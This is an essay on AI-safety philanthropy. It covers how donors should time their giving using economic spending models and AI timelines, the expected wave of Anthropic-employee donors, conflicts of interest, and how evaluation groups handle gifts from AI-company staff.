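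Other funders would find it hard to make up for even a partial cut by Coefficient Giving. If it halved its $1.2 billion of AI safety giving, they would have to raise theirs from $400 million to $1 billion, on the strict July tally, to keep the total the same.

### Preparing for a fall

If funding is going to drop, a donor has less reason to hurry. A dollar saved until a year when the field has half as much money could do up to twice as much good as a dollar given now, if it isn't invested in the shares whose fall caused the shortage. A donor who holds AI shares could therefore start by selling some as soon as the rules allow. A donor-advised fund can usually sell donated shares without paying capital gains tax, so an employee could donate shares early, have the fund diversify, and decide on the grants later.

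Multi-year grants help charities to plan, but only if the donor has set the money aside. When FTX collapsed, the Future Fund could not pay the grants it still owed, while Open Philanthropy was able to keep its own commitments. A donor whose wealth is mostly Anthropic shares could make a three-year grant, sell enough shares that day to cover it, and pay the charity year by year. She would miss any later rise in the share price, but the charity could sign contracts without having to follow the stock market.

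Charities need reserves of their own too. In early 2025, many AI safety groups were getting about 80% of their funding from Good Ventures. If a group that spends $10 million a year loses a donor who gave $8 million of it, a $10 million reserve would fill the gap for 15 months. If the donor had given only $4 million, the same reserve would last 30 months. Halving the group's dependence on its largest donor therefore protects it as much as doubling its reserve would, and probably costs less.

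Fixed costs make a sudden loss of funding worse. A group can cancel a conference within weeks, but it may owe rent or computing fees for years. Avoiding all such costs would be a mistake, since good researchers often want permanent jobs and a group that waits for guaranteed funding will hire nobody. A reasonable compromise is to sign long contracts only when the money is already in the bank, and to use pledged money for work the group could stop.

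## Mathematical models of when to spend

Economists have a standard way to work out how much a donor should give in a normal year. In 1928 Frank Ramsey published a model of how to divide money between saving and spending over time, and the same mathematics applies to a foundation. The answer depends on only a few inputs, and for AI safety the most important is usually when the donor expects transformative AI to arrive.

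### The simplest model

Suppose one funder pays for all the work on a problem and wants to do as much good as possible over time. Four symbols describe its situation:

- W is the funder's wealth today.
- r is the yearly return on its investments, after inflation.
- δ is the discount rate, the percentage by which good counts for less when it comes a year later.
- η measures how fast returns diminish within a year. If the funder spends x in a year, its next dollar does good in proportion to x^(−η). When spending doubles, the next dollar does half as much good if η is 1, and about 35% as much if η is 1.5.

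Each year the funder should spend this fraction of its wealth:

spending ÷ W = r − (r − δ)/η

To see why, compare a dollar spent now with a dollar invested for t years. The invested dollar grows to e^(rt) dollars, but good done at that point counts for less, by a factor of e^(−δt). On the best possible schedule, moving a dollar from one year to another cannot help, so a dollar must do equal good in both years:

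x₀^(−η) = e^((r − δ)t) × xₜ^(−η)

This is true only if spending grows at a constant rate, g = (r − δ)/η. Spending that starts at x₀ and grows at g forever has a present value of x₀/(r − g). That must equal W, so x₀ = W(r − g), which is the formula. The remaining wealth also grows at g, so the fraction spent is the same every year.

With r = 7%, δ = 2% and η = 1.5, the fraction is 7% − 5%/1.5, or 3.7%. A funder with $10 billion would give $367 million in the first year and 3.3% more each year after that.

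Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives the same formula and says it works only if δ is greater than r(1 − η). Otherwise the formula gives zero or a negative number. The funder could then always do more good by spending more slowly, but spending nothing forever would be the worst choice, so no best schedule exists. With a 7% return and a 2% discount rate, this happens when η is about 0.7 or lower. The formula also assumes that r, δ and η never change, that returns are certain, and that there are no other funders.

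A funder can apply a discount rate without caring less about people in the future. Trammell cites a survey of donors in effective altruism in which 377 people answered a question about this, and 44% of them gave a rate of zero. Michael Dickens, who writes about how donors should invest and give, lists other reasons to discount in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (2020). The money could become worthless, somebody could seize it, its future managers could have different values, or the best projects could already have enough funding by then.

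### How AI timelines change the answer

AI able to transform the world could end the opportunity to spend on AI safety, either by causing a catastrophe or by making donors' money irrelevant. Let h be the yearly chance of this. The chance that the opportunity still exists after t years is e^(−ht). Multiplying this by the ordinary discount factor e^(−δt) gives e^(−(δ + h)t), so the funder can use the same formula with δ + h in place of δ.

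If h is 15%, the total discount rate is 17% and the funder should spend 7% + 10%/1.5, or 13.7%, of its wealth each year. A funder with $10 billion would start by spending $1.37 billion a year, and its spending would then fall by 6.7% each year that AI does not arrive.

The table converts AI timelines into spending rates. It assumes that the yearly chance never changes and keeps the other inputs as before.

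| Median time until AI ends the opportunity | Yearly chance | Share of wealth to spend each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 23% | 19% |
| 4.6 years | 15% | 13.7% |
| 7 years | 10% | 10% |
| 14 years | 5% | 7% |
| 24 years | 3% | 5.6% |
| Never | 0% | 3.7% |

The other inputs matter less. At a 15% yearly chance of AI, the best yearly spending rate is 17% if η is 1, which is Carol N's share rule, and 12% if η is 2. Raising the investment return from 7% to 10% adds only one percentage point to the 13.7% rate. Donors who expect AI stocks to earn far more than 10% have a separate argument for waiting.

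Expected timelines to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, have shortened a lot since people first applied this model to AI. The surveys in Dickens's 2020 essay implied a yearly chance of AGI between 0.5% and 1.8%, and forecasts on the site Metaculus implied about 3%. A funder who believed the Metaculus forecasts would have spent 5.6% of its wealth a year, well under half of what it would spend if the yearly chance of AGI were 15%.

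Value drift gives individual donors another reason to spend sooner. Dickens estimates it at about 10% a year, based on surveys of effective altruists, compared with perhaps 0.5% for institutions built to last. Adding 10% to the discount rate raises the recommended spending rate from 13.7% to 20%. The 10% estimate may be too high for Anthropic's employees, since one survey found less drift among wealthier people. A donor can also reduce the risk by giving the money to an institution she trusts.

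The largest uncertainty is whether money will still be useful after transformative AI arrives. Dickens counts AI in the discount rate only to the extent that it causes extinction or creates so much abundance that money no longer matters. If a donor's money would remain as useful as before in half of the scenarios where transformative AI arrives, the 15% becomes 7.5% and the spending rate drops to 8.7%.

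An older model that gives some value to leftover money has even lower spending rates. Its best schedule peaks at about 3% a year if the median arrival date is 2050, and at 5% a year if the median is only a decade away. In an earlier draft that ignored leftover money, the funder spent a much larger share of the budget each decade. One critic objected that a donor's leftover money would barely matter compared with whether AI turned out to be safe. The critic is probably right about AI safety donors, who mostly give to prevent a catastrophe.

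### Money that has yet to arrive

A funder that is certain to receive more money should plan as if it already had that money. Suppose it holds $10 billion and knows it will receive another $30 billion, in present value, unless AI arrives first. It should spend 13.7% of $40 billion a year, which is $5.5 billion, or 55% of what it holds.

At that pace the $10 billion runs out in just over two years. If the new money comes later than that and nobody will lend against it, the funder has to spend more slowly. It should slow down even more if the money may never come, because if it doesn't, each dollar saved would do much more good.

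The table shows how much the funder should spend in each case, still assuming a 15% yearly chance of AI and η = 1.5. Amounts of new money are present values.

| New money the funder expects | Starting rate of spending | Share of the $10bn |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.4bn a year | 14% |
| $30bn for certain, in two years | $5.5bn a year | 55% |
| $30bn for certain, in five years | $2.8bn a year | 28% |
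| $30bn for certain, in ten years | $1.8bn a year | 18% |
| 90% chance of $33bn in two years, otherwise nothing | $3.1bn a year | 31% |
| 50% chance of $60bn in two years, otherwise nothing | $1.9bn a year | 19% |

A 50% chance of receiving $60 billion has an expected value of $30 billion, but it justifies only about a third as much spending as a guaranteed $30 billion. Even a 10% chance of receiving nothing reduces justified spending by more than 40%. Anthropic's founders can revoke their pledges, so a funder that counted the pledges at full value would spend much too fast.

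Delay also reduces the good a funder can do. If the $30 billion arrives in five years, spending will fall to about $2 billion a year by then and jump to $5.8 billion. The last dollar spent before the jump does about five times as much good as the first dollar spent after it. A funder that could borrow, even at a high interest rate, would gain a lot from spending some of the money before it arrives.

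Trammell's paper also covers a funder that lives on donations. If the funder has no savings and its donations grow at a rate g, it can spend at most r − g of the present value of those donations in a year, where r is the rate of return. With a 7% return and 2% growth, the limit is 5%, even if the funder would like to spend 13.7%.

These examples also assume that the new money belongs to the same funder, or to one with identical priorities. Coefficient Giving does not control what Anthropic's donors will give. If those donors choose projects that Coefficient Giving considers half as useful, it should count their money as much less than the full $30 billion.

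### Two funders with different timelines

Trammell mainly studies funders who share a cause but discount the future at different rates. In his model, two funders both care about the total amount the cause receives at each point in time, but the impatient one cares more about the early years. He finds that even a slight difference in patience can lead to the impatient funder paying for everything at first and the patient one giving nothing until the other's money has run out.

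The funders in his paper differ in how much they value the future, but a disagreement about AI timelines has the same effect in the equations. Suppose two funders have $10 billion each. One thinks there is a 15% chance each year that AI will arrive and end the opportunity to give, and the other thinks the chance is 5%. If each were the only funder, the first would spend 13.7% of its wealth a year and the second 7%. When both fund the same work, the first starts at $2.4 billion a year and spends everything in six years, while the second waits until the first has run out and then begins giving about $1.1 billion a year. By the first funder's estimate, there is only a 41% chance that AI will not have arrived by then.

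The impatient funder gains from moving first. It spends faster than it would alone because it knows that the other funder will pay for the later years. If both had to commit to a schedule at the start, the impatient funder's money would last almost eight years instead of six.

Other outcomes are possible, including some that both funders prefer. They could agree to spend at a rate between their preferred rates, and each could threaten to go back to taking turns if the other broke the agreement. AI safety funders know each other and can talk, so they might well reach such an agreement.

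An impatient funder may also doubt that the patient one will ever give. Trammell suggests treating the impatient funder in this case as if it cared only about its own grants. The impatient funder then spends at the rate it would choose alone, and the patient funder contributes later. In AI safety, revocable pledges give impatient funders some reason for this doubt.

Trammell shows that a minimum payout rule can hurt a patient funder almost as much as losing its whole fortune if the funder holds only a tiny share of the cause's money. The US minimum of 5% for private foundations is lower than the rate either funder in the example would choose on its own, but it would make the second funder give during the six years when it would otherwise give nothing.

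Critics doubt that donors need special institutions to save money for later giving. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025) points out that donors can keep their own money invested until an emergency, and that foundations already making grants can redirect them. Both points are fair, but a donor who waits alone is more exposed to value drift than an institution.

### Equal gifts until AI arrives

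A donor who does not want to estimate η can use a simpler rule. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) considers how fast to empty a donor-advised fund that might hold most of what he will ever give. He assumes that money will be worthless to him after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world. Giving earlier allows more time for gifts to compound, but giving later allows him to use better information. He does not know which advantage is larger, so he would like to give the same amount every year until the singularity.

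That means giving 20% of his starting wealth a year if it is certain to come in five years, and 10% a year if it is certain to come in ten. If both dates are equally likely, he splits the money in half and follows one plan with each half. In total, he gives 15% of his starting wealth a year for the first five years and, if it has not come by then, 5% a year for the next five.

The same method works for any set of possible arrival dates. The share he gives in year T is the sum of p(t)/t for every year t from T onwards, where p(t) is the probability of arrival in year t. With a median of seven years, he gives about 20% of his starting wealth in the first year and less in each later year. He tried two probability distributions, and the one with more weight on very long timelines still gave a first-year share of around 20%.

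A donor who knew that AI would arrive in exactly seven years would give 14% a year under this rule, so uncertainty makes Dickens give faster. The right rate doubles to 29% if AI arrives in 3.5 years and halves to 7% if it takes 14 years, and the average of those two rates is 18%.

Ramsey's formula gives only 10% for the same median of seven years. This is partly because a constant yearly chance of AI arriving leaves a 25% probability that it takes more than 14 years, and the funder saves for that possibility. If the date were known to be seven years away, the Ramsey funder would start at 16%. Two donors with the same median can therefore reasonably choose quite different rates, depending on how likely they think much earlier or later dates are.

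Dickens's model leaves out investment returns, which one commenter considered a serious omission. Dickens replied that including his usual assumption of a 5% annual return after inflation would change little. The model also omits expected growth in other people's giving, which another commenter said heavily influenced his own giving. Dickens advises recalculating before each gift, because every year without a singularity changes the odds.

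### From money to research and influence

Ramsey's model treats a grant as doing all its good in the year it is made, but a safety research result from 2027 may matter only when powerful AI arrives in 2032. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model in which money buys two things that accumulate.

In the model, one funder controls all the money and decides each year how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence, and how much to invest. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI systems. Influence is the ability to get AI developers to use that research, through personal connections or laws.

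In the version with their best guesses, the two stocks change as follows each year:

- New research equals research spending to the power 0.3. About 3% of existing research becomes obsolete.
- New influence equals influence spending to the power 0.2, multiplied by existing influence to the power 0.3 and by a factor for competition. About a quarter of existing influence fades away.

In the model, doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more new research, and doubling influence spending produces 15% more new influence. Influence becomes easier to gain once the funder has some, but competition makes it more expensive over time. A dollar in 2022 bought an estimated 60% as much influence as in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2% as much.

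In the model, nearly 90% of research is still useful after four years, compared with only 37% of influence. This favours paying for research early and for influence closer to the time when developers make their most important decisions. But the price of influence rises over time, which favours buying it earlier, and in the results influence spending falls faster than research spending after 2030.

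Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, in which a lot of one can partly make up for a lack of the other. The chance of success when AGI arrives is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so the first and last improvements do little and those in between help a great deal. The user defines success, for example as AGI that does not cause an existential catastrophe or AGI that shares human values.

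The funder wants to maximize the chance of success, averaged over the possible AGI arrival dates, with a 2% yearly discount for other risks. A computer searches for the best spending schedule because no simple formula gives it.

Cook and Corlouer ran the model with three timelines and three levels of difficulty. The levels correspond to a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022. The last column compares the best schedule with spending 4% of capital every year, split equally between research and influence.

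| Median arrival of AGI | Difficulty | Average yearly spending, 2022–2030 | Gain in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Easy | 25% | 38% |
| 2030 | Medium | 30% | 39% |
| 2030 | Hard | 35% | 12% |
| 2040 | Easy | 18% | 18% |
| 2040 | Medium | 12% | 15% |
| 2040 | Hard | 6–8% | 6% |
| 2050 | Easy | 15% | 12% |
| 2050 | Medium | 10% | 12% |
| 2050 | Hard | 5–9% | 2% |

They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%.

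Because the curve is S-shaped, a hard problem leads to the fastest spending when AGI is near and the slowest when it is far away. If AGI is likely by 2030, the funder must spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is decades away, the funder can let its money grow and reach the steep part later. For the same reason, a richer funder should spend a larger fraction of its money, whereas in Ramsey's model the fraction doesn't depend on wealth.

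The gains in the last column are relative, so a 15% gain raises a 30% chance of success to 34.5%. In one set of runs, the model's measure of success rose by 22% when the funder had 50% more money, and by 111% when it had ten times as much. If the model is roughly right, choosing the best schedule in the middle case is therefore worth about as much as having a third more money, and changing the schedule costs nothing.

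The paper's summary gives the gain over current spending as 15% to 50%, but the paper's table shows gains of 2% to 39%, and another version of the text gives 5% to 35%. Compared with a funder that spends only its investment returns, the gain is generally 5% to 15%.

A later test supports only the lower recommended spending rates. It varied nearly all the inputs at random to find a single plan that did well on average. The best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-step plan was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. A funder that does not know which row of the table applies to it should therefore probably not spend 35%.

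The model can also include a fire alarm, a warning that AGI is about to arrive. If the funder can spend 10% of its money in the six months after the warning, its chance of success rises by 36%. Under the best plan, the funder also spends more before the alarm. This may be because the extra chance to spend works like extra money, and richer funders in this model spend faster.

### What better timelines are worth

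An extension of the model estimates how much a funder gains by correcting its timeline, using a short timeline with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039. A funder that went from being nearly certain of the medium timeline to being nearly certain of the short one, and changed its spending schedule accordingly, would raise its chance of success by about 40%. The opposite change would raise it by 20%.

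A funder gains almost nothing when its confidence in the short timeline changes by less than ten percentage points, and even a move from 40% to 60% makes little difference. More forecasting is therefore most useful to funders with extreme views that new evidence might overturn. A funder that already gives both timelines a substantial chance would do better to look for good grants than to forecast more.

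The 40% and 20% figures should not be taken too literally. According to the discussion of the results, the largest gains go to funders who are wrongly confident in short timelines, which seems to contradict the summary. On either reading, a confident mistake about timelines can do as much harm as a poor spending schedule.

### Objections to the model

An economist who had worked on the same problem thought the approach was largely right for a funder who controls the whole AI safety budget. For anyone else, he wrote, the problem becomes a game against other funders, as in Trammell's paper, and quickly gets too complicated to solve once it includes realistic details. Tristan Cook, one of the model's two creators, replied that AI safety funders have similar enough goals that treating them as one big funder is a reasonable approximation. This approximation is still defensible in 2026, because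 Coefficient Giving supplies between half and three quarters of the money, but it will be less so if Anthropic's donors give billions through their own advisers.

The economist also found mistakes that he thought made the numerical results unreliable. For example, the value of money spent after a fire alarm depended on whether the user entered amounts in dollars or in millions of dollars. Cook answered that the main results do not include a fire alarm, so this error may not affect the table, but the 36% gain from an alarm is much less trustworthy.

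Another reader felt that spending so much faster would clearly be a terrible idea and tried to work out why. The model assumes there is always another project to fund that is only slightly worse than the last. But funders may already have paid for everything they think is worthwhile, and careless spending could damage the field's reputation. If some grants do harm, the best spending rate could be far below the model's.

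Cook and Corlouer acknowledge other weaknesses in their model. They expect the biggest to be that it mostly ignores research by people outside the community. If outsiders do most of the important research, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that grants cannot delay AGI, although some donors support policy groups to delay it. Including this possibility would favour spending more on influence.

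The model also leaves out new donors, because money in it grows only in proportion to what the funder already has. After early experiments with new donors, the pair doubted that including them would change their advice much. In the simpler Ramsey example, however, $30 billion of new money that is certain to arrive quadruples the best rate of spending, so the effect of new donors needs more work before anyone relies on the model to plan for Anthropic's donors.

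### Which inputs have changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer published their results in October 2022, just before FTX collapsed, and more than half the wealth in their starting estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. Several other inputs are also now out of date.

| Input | In the 2022 model | Late 2026 | Effect on the best spending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for AI safety | $4bn, and very probably under $15bn | Perhaps $72bn from Anthropic shares alone, mostly not yet available | Higher |
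| Median arrival of AGI | 2040 in the middle case | About 2033 in Dickens's example | Higher |
| Growth of the money | 20% a year, slowing to 8.5% | Large new pledges, with share prices that can move by half within weeks | Unclear |
| Yearly spending | Roughly $110m from the two largest funders | About $1.6bn from all funders | Unclear |

The rise in spending is hard to interpret. It should have produced more research and influence, which may have moved the field towards the steep part of the curve, where extra money does the most good. It may also have used up the best opportunities. Nobody seems to have rerun the model with current figures.

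Cook has since written that more aggressive donating makes sense because capital most likely won't be useful after superintelligence. The model already assigns no value to leftover money, so this argument mainly affects donors who had planned to keep some for afterwards.

This year's $1.6 billion is about 2% of $72 billion, as low a rate as the one Cook and Corlouer criticised. But most of the $72 billion is not yet available, so only funders with money in hand, mainly Good Ventures, could act on the models now. A payout rate of 5% to 10%, the range considered earlier, would be below the 13.7% that Ramsey's formula gives for a 15% yearly chance of AI, even without counting future money. Part of the gap may be justified, because Good Ventures also funds global health and farm animal welfare, where the arrival of AI might not end the opportunity to do good.

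## Giving before the new donors arrive, and funding what they will not

The spending models suit a funder large enough to set a whole field's budget. Most donors are far smaller and have a simpler choice. They can give before Anthropic's founders and employees do, while money is still fairly scarce, or they can look for projects those donors will never want to fund.

### Kaufman's case for front-loading

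The best-known argument for giving early is Jeff Kaufman's *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). Kaufman, who works at SecureBio, normally gives away half his income, but that December he was considering giving from his savings too. Many Anthropic employees shared his views on charity, and the company was reportedly considering a stock market listing, so he thought the groups he most wanted to support might soon have more money than they could use well.

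His example is a charity that will get $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give it all now or give half each year. The second $100,000 would raise this year's budget by 9%, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, but next year's by only 1%. If each 1% added to a budget does the same amount of good, that $100,000 would do almost nine times as much good this year.

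In a reply to a commenter, Kaufman put more weight on smooth funding than on diminishing returns. A charity with a slightly larger budget this year can hire people and test programmes before the $10 million arrives, so it will probably use the $10 million better.

Kaufman also regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it. A few thousand dollars can matter a great deal to a group before a large funder supports it, and very little afterwards. This lesson is hard to apply because donors have to guess which groups will later win large grants.

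*Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (Kaufman, 2026) reports that, following his own advice, he and his wife gave 81% of their 2025 income, or about $143,000, partly from savings. By then his main reason was how AI might affect the value of his savings. If AI goes very badly, they will be mostly useless, and if it goes very well, his family won't need them. They matter only if the world stays fairly normal, which he thinks is becoming unlikely. The couple would still have about $1 million after paying off their house, so donors without similar savings should be careful about copying them.

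Kaufman's forecast has held up well so far. One commenter on the post gave a 50% chance that Anthropic would never list its shares, and the median date on a prediction market was June 2027. Anthropic listed seven months before that. By Manifund's figures, AI safety giving has risen 3.3 times since 2025, so under Carol N's share rule a dollar given in 2025 did about three times as much good as a dollar given in 2026. Most of the increase came from established donors, especially Coefficient Giving, which increased its giving partly to prepare for the new donors Kaufman expected.

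### How much money must grow to make waiting worthwhile

If the field's spending quadruples in two years and the value of the next dollar falls in proportion, a dollar given then will do a quarter as much good as a dollar given now. A donor who waits would need to earn 100% a year, turning each dollar into four, to do the same amount of good.

But the new money may not come. If there is a 60% chance that spending quadruples, and nothing changes otherwise, a later dollar does on average 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55 times as much good as a dollar today. To do as much good later as it would today, the donor's money must grow to 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times its current size. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities and for a milder assumption about diminishing returns.

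| Chance that spending quadruples | Growth needed if a dollar then does a quarter as much good | Growth needed if it does half as much good |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 times (100% a year) | 2.0 times (41% a year) |
| 80% | 2.5 times (58% a year) | 1.7 times (29% a year) |
| 60% | 1.8 times (35% a year) | 1.4 times (20% a year) |
| 30% | 1.3 times (14% a year) | 1.2 times (8% a year) |

Ordinary investments rarely return more than 10% a year for long, so giving early is better than waiting in nearly every row. A donor who thinks the new money is unlikely to arrive and that diminishing returns are mild could reasonably wait.

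AI shares might grow fast enough, but they would tend to grow when the donor's money is least useful. Say there is a 60% chance that the new donors come, and her shares quadruple if they do and stay flat if they don't. Her money then grows 2.8 times on average, well above the 1.8 in the table. But she still only breaks even, because if the new donors come, each dollar does a quarter as much good, and if they don't, she has only what she started with.

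These calculations apply only to work that the new donors will also fund. If there is the same 60% chance that they fund a group, but they would raise its budget by only 10%, a donor who waits two years needs her money to grow by just 6% in total, which she could earn in a savings account. So a donor who likes two groups equally might fund the one popular with Anthropic's staff this year and the less popular one later, as long as the second can survive until then.

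### Coefficient Giving's reasons for speeding up

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, made a version of Kaufman's argument in September 2026. It wrote that organisations need time to expand, hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years. A group that can at most double its staff each year has to start growing early to be large when the new donors arrive.

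This reason for giving early does not depend on the share rule. Even if a dollar to an established group did as much good in 2028 as in 2026, a dollar that helped the group grow in 2026 would also make the 2028 money more useful. Charities outside AI safety are preparing in a similar way. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to very poor households by phone, raised investment this year to build a larger supply of cheap handsets. Without more phones, it would struggle to reach many more people when donations rise.

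Coefficient Giving has changed how it works as well as how much it gives. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after a first conversation, the organisation approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving has also encouraged strong grantees to ask for more computing power and higher salaries, and launched Project Tailwind, which looks for people, including staff of AI companies, to found ambitious new organisations.

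Small donors could once give faster than foundations, sending a cheque while a foundation was still investigating. That advantage has shrunk, but Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its grantmaking, and it still turns down good proposals. A donor who knows a small group well can fund it without making it wait for a busy grantmaker.

### When early giving goes too far

Some commenters on Kaufman's post doubted that Anthropic's staff would give much. One knew of surprisingly few people under 40 who had given away millions after a windfall. These doubts weaken the case for giving early but don't defeat it, because the break-even calculations already include a chance that no money comes.

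Large funders can remove the advantage of giving early. If Coefficient Giving expects later dollars to do less good, it can move its own spending forward until a dollar does about as much good in either year, and a small donor would then gain nothing by hurrying. A commenter argued in December 2025 that large funders should already have done this, and said he would be surprised if the value of the next dollar fell much between 2025 and 2026. He was right that a large funder would respond, but Coefficient Giving took most of 2026 to do so, and people who gave before then probably did more good.

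Many donors have given early because of the same argument, each assuming that somebody else will be able to give in 2028, so they could all run out of money at the same time. One reader commented on *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* that he too had brought forward so many donations that he had very little cash left.

Suppose existing donors as a group plan to give $1.6 billion now and $1.6 billion in two years, and there is a 60% chance that new donors will add $4.8 billion to the later sum. Under the share rule, and with no investment returns, existing donors do the most good by moving about $520 million, roughly a third of their later giving, to the present. If the new donors then stay away, spending falls from $2.1 billion to $1.1 billion, which would be painful but survivable. If existing donors had moved all of their later giving, the field would have nothing to spend in two years.

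The field may already have done most of this. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding rose by about $650 million in 2026, though some of that covers later years and some reflects greater wealth. A donor reading Kaufman's post today should therefore be less eager to give away all her savings than one who read it when it came out.

### What Anthropic's donors may leave out

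New donors could also arrive on time but prefer to fund different work. Commenters on Kaufman's post expected Anthropic's staff to favour American projects and work close to their own expertise, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. One doubted that the listing would help groups that want to pause AI development.

In March 2026, Transformer made a similar prediction about the campaign group PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It expected the money to go to groups that test models, study alignment or design rules that companies would accept. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Employees who agree with him will probably think pause campaigns are a poor use of money, regardless of their financial stake in the company.

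Their shares could still affect their judgement. At the listing price, a law that cut Anthropic's value by 10% would take about $400 million from the shares each founder plans to keep and $1.6 billion from the shares each has pledged. Even a founder with no interest in personal wealth would therefore have a reason to hope the law was unnecessary. One employee has said that owning shares does not affect their decisions much. That may be true, but it is hard for anyone to check this about themselves.

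Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, thinks this kind of conflict has shaped grants for years. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she says that Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not looking into a pause, and that it really refused "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She also accuses its staff of lying to her.

The ties she has in mind are real. Moskovitz and Tuna still owned their Anthropic stake at the time of the refusal. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many staff have close ties to groups and communities that benefit from the organisation's grants. But these ties don't show why it turned Elmore down, since a funder with no stake in Anthropic could also have concluded that a pause campaign would fail or put off policymakers.

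One reader of Elmore's post thought the two sides disagreed about how the public would receive a pause movement, how much safety work people can do inside AI companies, and how likely a catastrophe is. Elmore replied that the disagreement is more fundamental, because effective altruists assume that AI safety requires good relations with the companies. A donor who supports a pause does not have to settle this argument, because the field's largest funder is unlikely to pay for pause advocacy whichever explanation is right.

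PauseAI US is also very small. It had three staff and a projected budget of $440,000, and Elmore hoped to raise $1 million in 2026. It has received some institutional funding, from SFF and the Future of Life Institute. In the Effective Altruism Forum's 2024 donation election, in which readers vote on how to divide a pot of money, it ranked well but just missed a share.

Groups that want strong laws can struggle for funding too. The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for AI safety legislation. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that the usual donors had declined to keep funding it and that it would have to close within 30 days without new money. He warned that closing would damage its relationships in Congress. A donor who waits until 2028 to fund groups like this might find that some have closed.

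### Would Anthropic's staff fund a slowdown?

Anthropic has thousands of employees who disagree about a lot. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* considers the objection that some of them might fund groups close to PauseAI, just as employees of drug companies donate to critics of the industry. It argues that the money can lean one way even if the donors don't all agree, because they hear the same news, share many friends and advisers, and gain from the same company's success.

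That seems right about most of the money, but a few dissenters could be enough to fund a group as small as PauseAI US. If one early employee gave it $250,000 of shares and the company's 3-to-1 match applied, the gift and match together would meet Elmore's whole $1 million target. Some former staff are certainly critical of the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and that the speakers included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned over safety in September.

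The protesters wanted a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI without human help. Anthropic's position is closer to theirs than its critics sometimes suggest. On 4 June 2026, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company published *When AI builds itself*, an essay supporting the option of a slowdown. In it, Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. The company also promises research on how to verify this, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

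Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would achieve much less than a coordinated one, since it would mainly change who was in the lead. Employees who accept this may well fund research on detecting secret training runs or drafting international agreements. They seem much less likely to fund a group that campaigns for Anthropic to stop now, whatever its rivals do. A donor looking for neglected work should therefore expect public campaigns to stay short of money for longer than verification research.

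### Groups that turn the money down

Some groups would be popular with Anthropic's staff but won't take their money. METR, whose evaluations can embarrass an AI company, currently cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" presumably cover grants that an employee recommends through a donor-advised fund.

METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was then open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. Its stricter policy makes sense now that those employees could easily outspend everyone else. METR still gets free access to the companies' models, so it is not completely independent of them, but studying the newest models would be hard without that access.

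By contrast, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which campaigns for outside audits of AI companies, accepts gifts from those companies' current and former non-executive employees. Its founder, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, told Fortune that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). Brundage describes AVERI as a think tank and expects other firms to carry out the audits, so a looser rule on gifts is easier to defend there than at METR, which assesses the companies itself.

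Other groups have rules about company money but say less about gifts from staff:

- Apollo Research tests models for deception and charges companies for the work. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that evaluation.
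- FAR.AI limits income from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its revenue. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* applies the same limit to charitable bodies acting for those developers, which would probably include Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund.
- Epoch AI has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. In Epoch AI's *Funders*, it says it looks for full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It also invests part of its savings in AI and chip shares.

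In March, Transformer found that FAR.AI, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from employees of AI companies. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, and its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, refuses personal donations from staff of leading AI companies.

A donor can influence a charity without asking for anything, because staff who hope that a wealthy AI company employee will renew her gift may soften a report about her employer. Anthropic's safety policy recommends reviews by outside bodies with no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do those reviews.

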